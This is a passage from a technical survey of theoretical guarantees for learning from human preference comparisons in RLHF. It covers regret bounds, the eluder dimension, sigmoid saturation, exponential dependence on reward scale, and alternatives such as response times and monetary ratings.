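When β > 0, the learner never completely stops producing a worse response, and it produces that response more often if the reference policy favours it.

Li and Yan therefore assume a limit on how far the reference policy can disagree with people. There must be numbers m and τ, both at least 1, such that whenever the odds of people preferring one response to another are at least τ to 1, the reference policy gives the worse response at most m times the probability of the better one. In the three-response example with a weak reference policy, m is roughly the number that they use to make the good responses rare. Under this assumption, regret is at most of order

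(τ + m^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · poly(A, r_max, log T).

The exponent on T arises because the data and the policy affect each other. After n comparisons of a pair with a very large gap, the data rule out gaps much smaller than log n, but the learner may still underestimate the true gap. Its policy may therefore keep producing the worse response with probability about m · n^(−1/β). Over T rounds, n grows to about (mT)^(β/(β+1)), up to a factor that depends on α_T and r_max. The table gives this count for m = 11,000 and a million rounds.

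| β | Exponent of T in the regret | Sample complexity grows as | Repeats of a pair with a very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1/ε² | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1/ε^2.02 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 1/ε^2.1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1/ε³ | 105,000 |

The slowdown is therefore minor at the KL weights reported for InstructGPT. The polynomial factor, which is A³ · r_max² · log²T in the appendix, matters more. At A = 10, r_max = 10 and β = 0.02, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than 10^14 rounds, even ignoring its constant factor.

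The bound is polynomial only if τ and m count as parameters of the problem. Setting τ just above e^(r_max) makes the assumption hold for every reference policy, but then the start-up term is exponential in the reward scale. Similarly, m^β equals e^(r_max) if m = e^(r_max/β).

The appendix also considers a stricter assumption, that the odds of people preferring one response to another are at most μ times the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy. The regret then grows as μ^(β/(3β+2)) · T^((2β+1)/(3β+2)), again up to a polynomial factor. At β = 1, the exponent on T is 0.6 instead of 0.667. But μ can be far larger than m, because the reference policy must now favour good responses almost as strongly as people do. In the example with r_max = 10 and m = 11,000, μ is about 2.4 × 10^8.

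Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor forces a slower rate in T when β is above zero, but they have no matching lower bound. The log T bounds for greedy sampling do not refute the conjecture, because they contain a factor exponential in 1/β.

### Beyond a single prompt

Theorem 1 covers only bandits without prompts because its proof counts how often the learner has compared each pair of responses. After N comparisons of a pair, the error in the learner's predicted outcome, measured as a KL divergence, is at most of order α_t · r_max/N. The main argument applies only once N reaches a large multiple of α_T · r_max, and the proof allows a loss of up to order r_max for each comparison before that. If every prompt is new, N never exceeds 1 and the proof gives no useful bound. Li and Yan name prompts as a direction for future work.

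Several later papers address parts of this problem. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* handles prompts by assuming that rewards are linear in known features of the prompt and response, so a comparison on one prompt gives information about others. Its method, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs whose features differ from those in past comparisons. The proven width of its confidence interval for a reward gap is proportional to the exponential factor κ. The implementation avoids this factor by using a width scaled to the typical uncertainty of past comparisons, but the confidence guarantee still contains it.

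*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a pairing rule similar to Li and Yan's. One response comes from an earlier policy and the other from an explorer, a separate policy that seeks responses on which the data still allow large disagreement. The method targets a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. It works with general preferences instead of Bradley–Terry rewards, so it doesn't extend Theorem 1 to reward regret with prompts.

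The closest extension is *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), which bounds the cumulative reward regret of both responses for general reward classes, whereas SE-POPO's reward guarantee is for the policy it finally returns. The new method chooses the two responses by different rules, and its analysis depends on the reward gap within each query. Earlier analyses for linear rewards could already use the sigmoid's slope at the pairs actually compared instead of its smallest possible slope, but according to the paper, those tools do not carry over directly to general reward classes.

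## General reward classes and the exponential hidden in complexity measures

Every bound for a general reward class contains a number that measures how hard the class is to explore. In SE-POPO's guarantee, which is proportional to d · R_max⁷, that number is d. If d grows exponentially with the reward scale R_max for some class, the guarantee for that class is exponential too, although the formula looks polynomial. Whether this happens depends on the class, the complexity measure, and which pairs the learner may compare.

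### What the eluder dimension counts

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. For a class of functions and an accuracy ε, a new point is independent of the earlier points if two functions in the class differ by more than ε at the new point, even though their squared differences at the earlier points sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of its predecessors at the same accuracy, which can be ε or any larger value. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes each point in such a sequence as a surprise to the learner.

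*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows that the dimension never exceeds the number of points, and that for linear functions of d features it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. A linear function has only d unknown coefficients, so d well-chosen observations determine it everywhere. An optimistic learner with N candidate functions has regret of order √(dimension · T · log N), regardless of the number of actions.

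### How a sigmoid inflates the dimension

Suppose the reward is linear in d features but the learner sees only comparisons. It must then predict win probabilities, each a sigmoid of a linear function. If two candidate reward functions disagree about a reward gap by some amount, their predicted win probabilities differ by at least 1/κ and at most 1/4 of that amount.

These two limits are far apart, and the standard proof uses both. If squared differences in win probability over the earlier pairs sum to ε², squared differences in the reward gap may sum to κ²ε². But a difference of just over 4ε in the reward gap may be enough for a surprise on the next pair. In the worst case, each surprise therefore removes only 16/κ² as much uncertainty as it would for a linear function, so the proof has to allow κ²/16 times as many surprises, or about 3 × 10^7 times as many at R_max = 10.

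The regret bound grows with the square root of the dimension, so it gains a factor of κ/4, or about 5,500. This factor is the ratio of largest to smallest slope that the textbook gives for such models. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that the dimension can be unbounded without some lower limit on the slope.

An example shows that the growth is more than a loose estimate. Geometers know an arrangement of 4,320 unit vectors in 16 dimensions in which no two are less than 60 degrees apart. Keeping one vector from each opposite pair leaves 2,160, and the inner product of any two lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Let each vector u_j stand for a response, and let there be 2,160 candidate reward functions, with candidate i giving response j the reward

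20 · (⟨u_i, u_j⟩ − 3/4).

This is linear in 17 features (the 16 coordinates and a constant). Under candidate i, response i has reward 5 and every other response has a reward between −25 and −5. The second response in every comparison is a fixed one with reward 0, so R_max is 30. Response i is preferred to this fixed response 99.3% of the time, and each of the others is preferred to it at most 0.67% of the time.

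Suppose the learner has tried the first thousand responses and lost with all of them. The remaining candidates all predicted those losses, so their squared differences on the thousand pairs sum to less than 0.05. They still disagree about response 1,001, which one of them gives a 99.3% chance of winning. The same kind of disagreement occurs at every response in the list, so the eluder dimension at ε = 0.4 is at least 2,159. If the learner could observe rewards directly, 17 observations would be enough to determine the reward function.

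The number of such vectors grows exponentially with the number of features, so the dimension can grow like e^(R_max/3) if the number of features grows in proportion to R_max. With a fixed number of features, the same construction gives only polynomial growth. All of this follows from the definition but is not a published result.

### The published lower bound

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove a lower bound for learners that choose one action at a time. Each action has a linear score between −S and S, and a sigmoid turns the score into the action's average cost. They measure errors by the excess log-loss, which is the extra average log-loss from predicting with a wrong function instead of the true one. For S of at least 4, they construct problems in which the eluder dimension is at least

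(d − 1)/(4b) · exp(b/4300), where b is the smaller of S (rounded down) and d − 1.

The lower bound is exponential in S only if the number of features grows with S. The constant of 4,300 also makes it very weak. At S = 5 and d = 10 it equals 0.45, which is uninformative because every nontrivial class has dimension at least 1.

The constant comes from the smallest permitted value, S = 4. Their more general theorem gives a better exponent for large S, which approaches S/40 when there are enough features. Even then, with more features than S, the bound exceeds d − 1 only from about S = 290. In their setting κ is about 3e^S, so the proven growth is roughly κ^(1/40), while the upper bound above allows κ². Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite the result as proof that the usual dimension necessarily scales with κ, which is stronger than what the theorem proves. The theorem does rule out any bound on this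 dimension that is polynomial in S and d.

### Moving κ out of the main term

This difficulty first arose in research on logistic bandits. In 2010, Filippi and colleagues gave a regret bound that grows as κ√T. Like the proof for XPO, their analysis uses the smallest slope of the sigmoid for every observation.

Faury and colleagues in 2020, and Abeille and colleagues in 2021, used the slope at the actions the learner actually plays. Ben Yahmed and colleagues quote the resulting bound as

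d√(σ̇* · T) + κ,

where σ̇* is the slope of the sigmoid at the best action. The factor κ has moved to a start-up cost, a term that does not grow with the number of rounds. If the best action lies on the flat part of the sigmoid, σ̇* is about 1/κ and the main term is even smaller than it would be without the sigmoid. This is possible because regret in a logistic bandit counts lost probability of a yes, and on the flat part an error in the score hardly changes that probability.

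For RLHF, regret should measure lost reward. Dividing by the slope σ̇* turns the main term into d√(T/σ̇*). With yes-or-no feedback on single responses and a best response that gets a yes 99.995% of the time, 1/√σ̇* is about 150. With comparisons it is 2, because a learner that has finished learning compares the best response with itself. Each side then wins with probability 1/2 at every reward scale, so the slope is 1/4.

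### Steep sigmoids that no algorithm can handle

Large rewards make good and bad actions easier to distinguish, so it seems odd that they should make a logistic bandit hard. Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) investigated when the difficulty is real in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*. In their model, an action a succeeds with probability σ(s · ⟨a, θ⟩), where a and θ are vectors of length at most 1, θ is unknown, and s sets the steepness. Earlier bounds, including that of Filippi and colleagues, grew like e^s.

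Thompson sampling draws a value of θ from the learner's current beliefs and plays the best action for that value. Suppose the possible actions and values of θ are the same set of unit vectors. Then, at any steepness, the regret of Thompson sampling, averaged over the learner's prior beliefs about θ, is at most of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor.

Their more general bound depends on the fragility dimension, which is the size of the largest group of models in which each model's best action succeeds less than half the time under every other model. When actions and models are the same set of unit vectors, this dimension is at most d + 1, because no more than d + 1 vectors can all form obtuse angles with one another. With probability at least 1/(2(d + 1)), Thompson sampling then draws an action that succeeds at least half the time, so the learner soon finds one. The general result requires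 that each model's best action succeed more than half the time under that model. Dong and colleagues conjecture that dependence on e^s is unavoidable without this condition.

In other cases the fragility dimension can grow exponentially with d, and then no algorithm does well. Suppose there are N actions, each equally likely beforehand to be the best. The best one succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/N, and every other succeeds with probability at most 1/N. By their Proposition 11, any algorithm's regret then grows linearly for the first N/2 − 1 rounds. They conclude that a regret bound that depends on the models only through d and the best action's success probability cannot be both polynomial in d and sublinear in T.

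Multiplying all the rewards in the example with 2,160 responses by 1.6 raises R_max to 48, and the example then meets these conditions. If a learner must always compare against the fixed opponent, each comparison effectively gives a yes or no answer about one response, so the proposition applies. Every such learner has linear regret for the first 1,079 rounds. The large eluder dimension therefore reflects a real obstacle to learning in this example, not only a weakness of the measure.

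But it is an obstacle only because the opponent is fixed. If the learner compares two poor responses, the one whose vector is closer to the best response's vector nearly always wins. The inner products in this arrangement are all multiples of 1/4, so at R_max = 30 two poor responses either have equal rewards or differ by at least 5. A few dozen of these comparisons should be enough to identify the best response among the 2,160. Dong and colleagues consider only direct feedback on single actions, so their lower bounds do not cover a learner that can compare two responses of its choice.

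### Localising the dimension

Bakhtiari and colleagues want regret bounds that improve when the best action has a very low loss. They give the example of online advertising, where even the best advertisement rarely gets a click. At a saturated optimum the average is about e^(−S), which should make the regret small, but an eluder dimension exponential in S can cancel the gain.

The remedy is to count surprises only up to a maximum size. If a candidate's excess log-loss on a pair is below 1/(4κ), its score on that pair can be off by no more than about 0.7. Over that range the slope of the sigmoid changes by at most a factor of about 2, so the class behaves almost like a linear one. The localised dimension is at most of order d times a logarithm, and does not depend on κ.

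Larger surprises still happen, and the proof counts them separately. The regret bound for the logistic model therefore has a main term without e^S and a second term that contains it. The bound holds even if the sigmoid model does not describe how the costs vary around their averages.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues object to this method. They say the localisation restricts attention to models close to the true one, so the bound must also include every round in which the learner's model is outside that neighbourhood for even one action. They argue that the proof counts only errors on the actions played, and that the correct count can grow in proportion to T. The 2026 text of *Eluder dimension* is a corrected version whose revised definition limits the size of the surprises instead of the set of models. The objection seems to concern the earlier definition, although this is an inference from comparing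 the two papers.

### How GINOP chooses a pair

Ben Yahmed and colleagues apply these ideas to comparisons in an algorithm called GINOP (Generic Informative Optimism), which works with general reward classes. At the start of each round, GINOP fits the reward function f̂ by maximum likelihood. It also keeps a confidence set of all reward functions whose log-loss on past comparisons is within a fixed margin of the best fit.

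The choice of loss matters most where outcomes are nearly certain. If the true win probability is 50% and a candidate predicts 50.9%, the excess log-loss is about 0.00016 per comparison. If the true probability is 0.1% and the candidate predicts 1%, the error is also 0.9 percentage points, but the excess log-loss is about 0.0067, some 40 times as large. Squared error would penalize both errors equally and keep many candidates that the data have effectively ruled out.

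GINOP then selects both responses in a single step, as the pair (y, y') that maximises

f̂(y) + f̂(y') + ω(y, y'),

where ω(y, y') is the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the reward gap between the two. The first two terms favour responses that look good, and the third favours pairs whose comparison would be informative. Comparing a response with itself has ω = 0, so the rule avoids it until little uncertainty is left. Earlier methods typically choose a leader and then a challenger, or first narrow the options to a set of plausible winners.

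As long as the confidence set contains the true reward function, this rule keeps each round's regret, the average reward lost by the two chosen responses, to at most ω for that pair. If the best response replaced one of the two, the new pair could not score higher, or GINOP would have selected it. This limits how far the estimated reward of the best response can exceed that of the response it replaced. The same argument applies to the other response, and adding the two inequalities cancels every term except ω for the chosen pair.

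### A dimension with the slope on both sides

To bound the sum of ω over all rounds, the analysis uses what Ben Yahmed and colleagues call the locally sensitive eluder dimension. A new pair now counts as a surprise if some candidate

- has a total excess log-loss of at most ε² on the earlier pairs, and
- has a squared error in the reward gap on the new pair that exceeds ε² after multiplication by the sigmoid's slope at the true gap.

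For small errors, the excess log-loss is half the slope times the squared error in the reward gap, so both conditions weight each error by the slope at that pair. Under the usual definition, the proof has to assume the smallest slope for the old pairs and the largest for the new one, which produces the κ² factor. With matching weights, a linear reward behaves like a linear function whose features have shrunk wherever the sigmoid is flat. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that the dimension is then of order d, up to a logarithm. The bound in the proof also contains a factor of 1 + S, so it grows only linearly with the reward range.

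For kernel methods, in which the reward is linear in infinitely many features, they bound the dimension by the maximum information gain, a standard measure of how much one can learn about such a function from T observations. They give no bound for neural networks.

### From pairs to total regret

The slope weights help only if most comparisons have a reasonable slope. Low regret ensures this, because a comparison is uninformative only when the two rewards are far apart, and then at least one response is poor and the round has high regret. For example, a pair with a gap of 10 has a slope of 0.000045, and its two responses lose at least 5 units of reward on average. In general, the slope at the chosen pair is at least 1/4 minus half the regret of the round.

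Inserting this into the sum gives an inequality of the form

R ≤ a + b√R,

where R is the total regret. The term a contains the slope-weighted errors, which the new dimension controls without κ. The term b covers rounds in which the sigmoid was flat, and b² is proportional to κ. Solving the inequality gives R ≤ 2a + 2b², and so regret of order

√(T · D · log N) + κ · D² · log N,

where D is the locally sensitive dimension. N is now the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class, so the bound also covers infinite classes. For linear rewards, both D and log N are about d, which gives d√T + κd³ up to logarithms.

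Ben Yahmed and colleagues say that earlier methods for linear dueling bandits have regret of order κd√T, and that the main term of GINOP's regret bound matches a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. They also credit Kayal and colleagues (2025) with removing κ from an earlier bound for kernelised rewards by working in phases.

### How long the start-up lasts

From this result, Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. That holds for the main term, d√T, but the start-up term, κd³, is large. With rewards between −5 and 5 (R_max = 10) and d = 10, κd³ is about 2.2 × 10^7, and d√T reaches that size only after about 5 × 10^12 rounds. The table repeats this calculation for other reward scales, omitting constants and logarithms.

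| R_max | κ | Rounds until the bound is below the largest possible loss | Rounds until d√T overtakes κd³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 9 × 10^5 |
| 5 | 150 | 30,000 | 2 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

The start-up cost also determines the sample complexity at any practical accuracy. Reducing the average shortfall to ε takes about d²/ε² rounds for the main term and κd³/ε for the start-up. In this example, an average shortfall of 1 would take around 100 rounds if the reward were observed directly with noise of about one unit, whereas GINOP's bound requires 22 million. The two guarantees agree only for shortfalls below 1/(κd), or about five millionths of a unit of reward. The number of comparisons in GINOP's bound is therefore still exponential in R_max.

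GINOP's bound is still a large improvement on the older κd√T bound. At R_max = 10, it becomes informative after 2.2 million rounds, compared with almost 500 million for the older bound. Its dependence on the accuracy ε is also better, with a κ/ε term in place of the older bounds' κ²/ε².

The paper's own constants would make the start-up longer. For S = 5, d = 10 and 10^12 rounds, the proof's explicit bound on D is about 35,000 instead of 10, and the start-up term contains D².

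But that square looks avoidable. The proof shows that the number of rounds with a weighted squared error above any level u is at most (B/u + 1) · D, where B is proportional to log N, up to logarithms. Summing the errors over levels gives a total of order B · D · log T, plus a term proportional to D, with no D² term. The paper instead uses an existing lemma that multiplies the two factors of D. With the direct sum, the start-up term for linear rewards falls from κd³ to κd², and the crossover at R_max = 10 comes at about 5 × 10^10 rounds instead of 5 × 10^12. This improved bound is an inference from the published proof, and it still contains the factor κ.

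With a finite list of responses, learning from comparisons does not require start-up regret of order κ, because the start-up term of RR-DB is proportional to R_max. In the example with 2,160 responses, the start-up regret of order κ disappears once the learner is allowed to pair poor responses with each other, as GINOP is. GINOP's simulations, which run for only 2,000 rounds, also show low regret long before the theorem gives any guarantee, so the bound may greatly overstate the start-up regret.

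Two further gaps separate the theorem from language models. GINOP assumes one fixed set of responses, with no prompts and no KL penalty. Prompts look easier to add, because the argument for each round and the eluder dimension both allow the set of available pairs to change, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues do not state such a result. Pair selection is the larger problem, because it requires searching over all pairs of responses and every reward function in the confidence set. They leave efficient computation for general classes to future work.

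### The dimension in SE-POPO's bound

The d in SE-POPO's bound is the number of features for linear win probabilities and the preference-based generalized eluder coefficient for general classes. Chen and colleagues do not bound this coefficient for any specific class. In both cases, d can hide a dependence on the reward scale, as the example with 2,160 responses shows. The calculations below are inferences from the definitions, not the paper's findings.

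The coefficient is the smallest d for which the learner's total overestimate of its win rates is at most √(d · Q) + √(d · T), where Q is the sum over all rounds of the squared errors on earlier pairs. Suppose the comparison policy always gives the fixed opponent, and the best response is the last one the learner tries. In each round, the learner predicts that the next response is the best one and overestimates its win rate by about 99 percentage points. After 2,159 rounds, the overestimates add up to at least 2,130, while Q is below 105 because all the candidates correctly predicted the earlier losses. The coefficient must therefore be at least 1,400 for a reward with 17 features.

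With more features it grows like e^(R_max/3), under the same condition as the eluder dimension. SE-POPO's bound is then exponential in the reward scale for linear rewards, although R_max appears explicitly only as a seventh power. The algorithm contributes to this dependence as well as the analysis. POPO keeps its opponent fixed for a whole pass, so it cannot pair poor responses with each other. Proposition 11 of Dong and colleagues therefore applies to its first pass whenever the reference policy always gives the same response.

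Assuming that win probabilities are linear does not avoid the problem either. In this example, each of the 2,160 candidates produces a list of win probabilities against the opponent, with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0. Writing all these lists as linear functions of the same features takes more than 2,100 features, compared with 17 for the rewards.

Linear rewards give nearly linear win probabilities only when reward gaps are small. For a gap z between −1 and 1, σ(z) is within 2 percentage points of 1/2 + z/4, so the win probabilities can be modeled with about as many features as the rewards. The linear assumption is therefore most natural at small reward scales, where the exponential factor is not a serious problem.

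SE-POPO's d stays small when coverability is low, because coverability depends only on the probabilities that policies assign to responses, not on the slope of the sigmoid. Coverability can still rise with R_max at a fixed KL weight, because larger rewards make the best policies concentrate on fewer responses. It never exceeds the number of responses.

| Class | SE-POPO's d |
|---|---|
| Win probabilities linear in d features | d, but the number of features may depend on R_max |
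| Low coverability | Small at every reward scale |
| Rewards linear in a fixed number of features | At most about κ²/16 times the number of features |
| Rewards linear in a number of features that grows with R_max | Can grow like e^(R_max/3) |

The entry for a fixed number of features comes from the same slope argument as the upper bound on the eluder dimension, and the true value may be far smaller. Unless a better bound is available, the part of SE-POPO's guarantee that depends on the reward scale is about 3 × 10^14 at R_max = 10. GINOP's start-up term has a factor of only 22,000 at the same R_max, so GINOP has the better proven guarantee for linear rewards, despite its explicit exponential.

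SE-POPO keeps its advantage over XPO. In the example, coverability is 2,160, close to SE-POPO's coefficient, so the hidden dimension enlarges both algorithms' bounds. But only XPO's bound has an additional exponential factor, e^(4R_max), which multiplies coverability.

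## Settings where comparisons cannot reveal enough

SE-POPO and the tournament methods avoid exponential dependence on the reward scale because the learner can pick the best response to each prompt. To do this, it needs to learn which of two responses is better, but rarely by how much. Under some other objectives, the learner must instead weigh one reward gap against another. If the gaps are large, the outcome of each comparison is nearly certain and reveals little about their sizes, whichever algorithm is used and whichever pairs it chooses.

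Three examples show how comparisons can reveal too little. They follow from the Bradley–Terry model by short calculations and are not published results. Each involves two possible worlds in which different policies are best. If one comparison comes out differently in the two worlds with probability at most p, then at least one of n comparisons differs with probability at most n · p. As long as n · p is well below 1, the learner probably sees the same data in both worlds and chooses the same policy, which is wrong in one of them. Choosing pairs adaptively doesn't help, because a learner that has seen the same data chooses the same next pair.

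### A gamble against a sure outcome

In the first example, an action's outcome can be random. A trajectory is a full course of events, which annotators can compare with another. Action A leads with equal probability to a trajectory worth R or to one worth 0, so it is worth R/2 on average. Action B always leads to the same trajectory, which is worth R/2 + 1 in one possible world and R/2 − 1 in the other. B is therefore better than A by 1 in the first world and worse by 1 in the second. Choosing between them by coin toss loses 1/2 on average compared with always taking the better action, so the learner needs data only to guarantee a smaller loss.

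At R = 20, the comparisons look like this:

| Pair | Upset rate if B's trajectory is worth 11 | Upset rate if it is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 against 0 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 485 million |
| 20 against B's trajectory | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 60,000 |
| B's trajectory against 0 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 8,100 |

The upset rates in the last two rows differ between the two worlds by about 0.000107. After n comparisons, the learner's average losses in the two worlds add up to at least 1 − 0.000107 · n, so keeping both at or below 0.1 takes at least 7,500 comparisons. For general R, the minimum is about 0.34 · e^(R/2), which is 1.1 million at R = 30 and 165 million at R = 40.

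A simple rule comes close to this limit. The learner compares B's trajectory alternately with the other two until it has seen three upsets, in which B's trajectory either beats the valuable one or loses to the worthless one. The first kind of upset suggests that B is better, and the second suggests that A is. Each upset favors the better option 88% of the time, so the majority of three is right 96% of the time. At R = 20, the rule takes about 43,000 comparisons.

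The exponent is R/2 only because B's trajectory lies halfway between the others. Suppose instead that A yields its prize one time in ten, the prize is worth R or R − 10, and B is worth R/10 − 1/2 in both worlds. The smallest informative gap is now 0.9R − 9.5. At R = 40, reducing the average loss to 0.05 in both worlds takes more than 2 × 10^11 comparisons.

Label noise makes the two cases harder to distinguish. If annotators mislabel 1% of comparisons at random, the upset rates at R = 20 are about 1.002% and 1.012%. The difference equals one standard error only after about 900,000 comparisons, and the learner also has to know the annotators' error rate to within about 0.01 percentage points.

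These problems are hard because there are no trajectories with intermediate rewards. With a chain of trajectories spaced one unit apart in reward, the learner could measure each small gap and add them up. It could then distinguish the worlds at two standard errors with about 5.1 · R² comparisons, or 8,200 at R = 40. But the learner cannot create trajectories that the environment never produces.

Wang and colleagues give two necessity results to justify assuming a known sigmoid with a minimum slope. One is the earlier gamble example, in which preferences jump from 0 to 1. This corresponds to infinite R, so it shows that identification can fail but not how many comparisons are needed when rewards are finite.

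Their other result concerns an unknown link function, the function that turns a reward gap into a win probability. Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The sigmoid fits these win rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and a piecewise linear function fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so it is better than the middle outcome only under the second. The printed proof swaps the two probabilities, which makes the gamble worse than the middle outcome under both sets. The corrected example shows that without the link function, even exact win rates may not determine which option is better, and that this can happen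 when no preference is close to certain.

P2R is guaranteed to work with random transitions, using about e^(2R_max) comparisons. No algorithm could make the number of comparisons polynomial in R_max in that setting, although the best possible exponent is unknown.

### One prompt traded against another

Comparisons can reveal too little even without chance. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the learner can choose between only two policies. The first policy answers only the first prompt well, and the second answers only the second prompt well. Bad answers earn 0. A good answer to the first prompt earns 10, and a good answer to the second earns 12 in one world and 8 in another. The first policy therefore earns 5 on average, while the second earns 6 in the first world and 4 in the second.

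Comparisons on the first prompt give no information about which world is real. On the second, the bad answer wins once in 163,000 comparisons in one world and once in 3,000 in the other. Keeping the average loss to at most 0.1 in both worlds takes at least 2,400 comparisons on the second prompt. If the gaps are centred on G instead of 10, the minimum is about 0.11 · e^G, which is 53 million at G = 20. In this example, the exponent G is almost as large as the whole reward scale. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison directly links the gaps on the two prompts.

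Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove an impossibility theorem with the same structure in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one. Two preference orderings agree on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both orderings produce the same comparison data, so any algorithm picks the wrong model under one of them. Even unlimited data does not help, because their annotators always give the same answer about a given pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the worse response sometimes wins, and these upsets eventually reveal the gap, but only after exponentially many comparisons.

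Real models face such trade-offs if they can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum describe the feasible models as those the network can represent and that stay close to the pretrained one. They tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and it ended higher than it began on 27% of them, even though the overall loss fell. Some of those increases could reflect mislabeled pairs or overfitting, so the 27% doesn't measure how often trade-offs are forced.

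They also question whether log-odds are the right thing to measure. Correcting a spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice can both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements similar rewards. If rewards should reflect importance, even knowing every win rate exactly would lead to the wrong trade-offs.

### A fixed KL weight

A KL penalty forces a trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference policy, even within a single prompt. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, and the reference policy favours the worse one by just enough to cancel that gap. The odds against the better response under the reference policy are then m = e^(Δ/β) to 1, and the best policy under the penalty chooses each response half the time.

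Now let the true gap be Δ + β in one world and Δ − β in the other. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time in the first world and 27% in the second. A learner that cannot tell the worlds apart does best by giving each response half the time, which loses about 0.12β in either world. To do much better, it has to measure the gap to within about β. One comparison estimates the gap with a variance of about e^Δ, so the learner needs on the order of e^Δ/β² comparisons. By a more careful argument, an average loss below 0.06β in both worlds requires at least e^(Δ−β)/(4β²) comparisons when Δ is large.

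With β = 1 and a reward gap of 10, the reference policy gives the better response once in 22,000 draws, and at least about 2,000 comparisons are needed. With β = 0.02, the same reference policy cancels a gap of only 0.2, where the sigmoid is steep and e^Δ is only about 1.2. Cancelling a gap of 10 with β = 0.02 would require a reference probability of about 10^(−217). This obstacle therefore affects training with a heavy KL penalty much more than training with the KL weights reported for InstructGPT.

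### Why the polynomial guarantees survive

Each example breaks a condition that the positive theorems need.

| Example | Comparisons needed | What the polynomial theorems assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | About e^(R/2) | Each response has one fixed reward, and the learner can choose it |
| Two prompts | About e^G | The learner can return a policy that is best on every prompt |
| Fixed KL weight | About e^Δ/β² | SE-POPO lets β shrink to zero; Li and Yan allow a factor of m^β |

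The gamble needs random transitions, which XPO's theorem also excludes. A model writing a single answer doesn't face them.

The two-prompt example violates SE-POPO's assumption that the policy class is realizable. As β goes to zero, a realizable class includes a policy that gives the good answer to both prompts, so the relative importance of the prompts no longer matters.

In the KL example, m^β equals e^Δ, so the factor in Li and Yan's regret bound already contains the exponential. The example shows that some dependence on m is unavoidable at a fixed β. It doesn't settle their conjecture that avoiding the exponential forces a slower rate in T, because it concerns a fixed accuracy rather than how regret grows over time.

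### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so response times carry information about the reward gap even when the choice is predictable. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds on the EZ diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random noise added. The annotator chooses an option when the evidence reaches its barrier. Under this model, the choices alone follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

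When two options differ by z in log-odds, the mean decision time is 2 · tanh(z/2)/z times the mean for two equally good options. This ratio is about 0.22 for a gap of 9 and 0.18 for a gap of 11. For large z, mean decision time shrinks like 1/z, while the probability of choosing the worse option shrinks like e^(−z).

For the gamble at R = 20, the model implies that about 55 timed comparisons between B's trajectory and the worthless one would identify the world with a 5% error rate. Waiting for upsets took about 43,000 comparisons. The advantage of timing grows with the reward scale, because the number of timed comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the gap.

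Sawarni and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear rewards. As the true parameter vector gets longer, the asymptotic variance of the usual estimate from choices grows exponentially, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly. Their method first roughly estimates the reward and the expected response time, then refits the reward with a loss designed so that small errors in those estimates largely cancel.

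The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The diffusion model is correct, and one reward function describes all annotators.
- The height of the barrier and the time spent on reading and responding are known. An appendix extends the method to an unknown barrier, which rescales the reward, and argues that errors in the assumed reading time have only a second-order effect.
- The pairs are independent draws from one distribution, so the theorem says nothing about exploration.
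- The finite-sample results also require a bound on the reward, although their dependence on it is polynomial.

For language models, the obvious worry is that variation in reading time will hide differences in decision time. If two equally good answers take ten seconds to decide between, the decision times for gaps of 9 and 11 differ by only 0.4 seconds. If reading time has a standard deviation of ten seconds, the learner needs about 6,700 comparisons instead of 55, even when the average reading time is known exactly. That number grows with the fourth power of the gap, which is still polynomial, but at R = 20 most of the advantage is gone.

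A barrier that varies between prompts would cause a different problem, because a slow decision would no longer mean a small gap. For example, annotators may be more cautious about medical questions than about style. This matters when trading one prompt against another, which requires comparing decision times across prompts.

No experiment in the paper uses response times from real people. The most realistic one takes prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a text-to-image dataset of about 500,000 examples, and uses an existing reward model to simulate both choices and response times. The new loss gave lower reward error and lower regret than learning from choices alone, as expected when the simulated choices and times follow the diffusion model.

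### Ratings in money

Annotators can also report directly how much better one response is than another. RLHF developers have mostly avoided numerical ratings because people use scales inconsistently. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask what an annotator would pay to replace one response with another. A $5 improvement should be worth as much as five $1 improvements, whether on the same prompt or on different ones. Points on an ordinary five-point scale don't add up this way. They then fit reward differences to the dollar amounts by minimizing squared error. If the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, and people value money linearly, this method always finds the best feasible model in the limit.

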